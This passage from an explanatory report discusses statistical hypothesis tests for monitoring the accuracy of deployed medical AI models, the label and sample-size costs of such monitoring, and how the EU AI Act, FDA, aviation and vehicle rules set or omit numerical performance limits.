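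Dolin and colleagues describe the usual checks as manual and sporadic, and want makers to use hypothesis tests with known error rates instead. A hypothesis test starts from a claim, such as "the model still works well enough", and rejects it only if the observed results would be unlikely were the claim true. They propose two such claims about performance. If M₀ is the score before release and M₁ the score now, the claims are

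M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  (the score has not dropped by more than τ)

M₁ ≥ m  (the score is still at least m)

Doctors choose the minimum performance τ and the largest allowed drop m according to what matters for patients. A model can meet one standard and not the other. For example, if its accuracy falls from 97% to 91%, it still meets a 90% minimum but exceeds a three-point limit on the drop.

Suppose a hospital requires a model to be at least 90% accurate. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when accuracy is exactly 90%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if accuracy falls to 85%. To achieve this, it needs about 250 cases with confirmed answers, and should raise the alarm if the model gets fewer than about 87% of them right. Noticing a fall to 88%, with the same false alarm risk and chance of detection, takes about 1,470 cases.

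If the hospital repeats the test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. It can keep the yearly risk below 5% by allowing each test a twelfth of that risk, but it then needs about 480 cases a month instead of 250. If it sets the minimum for sensitivity instead of accuracy, only patients who have the disease count towards the sample. In a screening programme where 2% of people have the disease, staff would have to confirm the diagnoses of about 12,500 people to find 250 such patients.

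A test's result also depends on what it assumes by default. Both of Dolin and colleagues' tests assume the model performs acceptably until the data show otherwise, so a maker that collects few labels is unlikely to detect a problem. With 30 cases, the hospital would raise the alarm at seven or more errors, and would detect a fall to 85% accuracy only about 15% of the time. A regulator could instead require the maker to show that accuracy is above 90%. With 30 cases, the model would then pass only if it got every one right, which a model with 90% accuracy would do about 4% of the time. This is the better rule for a device that can kill, because a shortage of labels would count against the maker.

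Dolin and colleagues propose another test to find declines that an average hides. It compares how right and wrong answers are spread across different kinds of patient before and after release, and can detect a model that has improved for younger patients and declined for older ones, even if its average accuracy is the same. Finding the worst-affected group is still an open problem, and a hospital may need sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to look for it. The amended AI Act allows makers and users of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when other data would not work and under strict safeguards.

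Labels are often the main obstacle. Tests that compare only the inputs don't need labels, but they miss concept shift. Dolin and colleagues suggest using substitutes for confirmed labels, such as billing codes, or 30-day readmission in place of a 90-day outcome, but warn that these may be noisy or become less reliable over time. They also suggest that staff label the cases where the model is least certain, which finds errors quickly. Staff still need to label a random sample to catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

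The tests also assume independent cases, so 250 would be too few if, for example, one badly adjusted scanner affected a whole week of patients.

Dolin and colleagues reject continuously updating models for clinics because such models need frequent labels and may adapt to random fluctuations. Continuous updating also leaves regulators without a fixed version to examine. Monitoring combined with a change control plan is slower, but it lets everyone tell which version was used for each patient.

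### Where the numbers are

| Text | What the maker has to show | Numerical pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 | Suitable data, and accuracy against limits set in advance | Maker sets it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | That people can understand, override and stop the system | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
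| AI Act, Article 72 | Performance throughout the system's life | None | Guidance due by September 2027 |
| FDA change control plans | That each update passes the agreed tests | Maker proposes it and the FDA reviews it | In use |
| EASA guidance | Coverage of the domain and expected performance on new data | None for the model in general | Guidance from 2024, rules proposed in 2025 |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | That the remaining risk is acceptable | Maker sets it | Published, voluntary |

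Numerical limits mostly apply to whole systems. Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours still applies to an aircraft that contains a learned model, and IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The rate for American drivers is about 2.7 deaths in the same time, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour. By the rule of three, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its vehicles meet the limit, which would take 1,000 cars driving day and night nearly three and a half years. The maker therefore needs other evidence before the first sale.

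A single minimum accuracy would not suit every model, because 95% might be impossible for a difficult diagnosis and far too low for an insulin pump. But a company that sets its own minimum has an incentive to choose one it can reach. Regulators could set a minimum for each use, or at least require companies to publish theirs and describe the test patients, so that buyers could compare products. Regulators can also restrict a use without setting a number, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

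### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the Commission began to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

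None of these duties requires a model to be accurate in a particular job. European Parliament Research reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a legal presumption of compliance.

The high-risk duties apply when somebody gives such a model a high-risk purpose. A company that turns a chatbot into a tool for sorting emergency patients becomes responsible for its data, accuracy and monitoring, although the company may know little about how the supplier trained the model. Article 25 of the Act requires suppliers to share the information the company needs, and the 2026 amendments add fines for those that do not. The company would still have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Monitoring is also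 harder for free text than for a diagnosis, because staff have to judge whether each reply was safe. Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their proposal.

### The cost of complying

Makers complain that they have to prepare for rules whose details do not exist yet. The European Parliament and Council partly agree. According to the 2026 regulation, delays in preparing standards and establishing national authorities have made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The regulation lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system, and allows the Commission to drop duties that another law already covers equally well. Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and the EU's device law, although the Commission proposed in December 2025 to treat them more like machinery.

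Some critics want the Act's requirements cut much further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the recent changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the changes delay the work without reducing it. The burden can be heavy, as the paperwork for Borg and colleagues' emergency brake showed. But much of the work is stating where a system should operate and testing it there, and a maker that skips it cannot know whether its product is safe.

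The treatment of older products is a more serious weakness. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties apply, it can keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption depends on the design, not the conditions of use, so a system can keep it even as hospitals replace their scanners and the mix of patients changes. A company that redesigns the system to correct the resulting errors may lose the exemption. This gives makers a reason to leave an ageing system alone, whereas the FDA's change control plans make updates easier.
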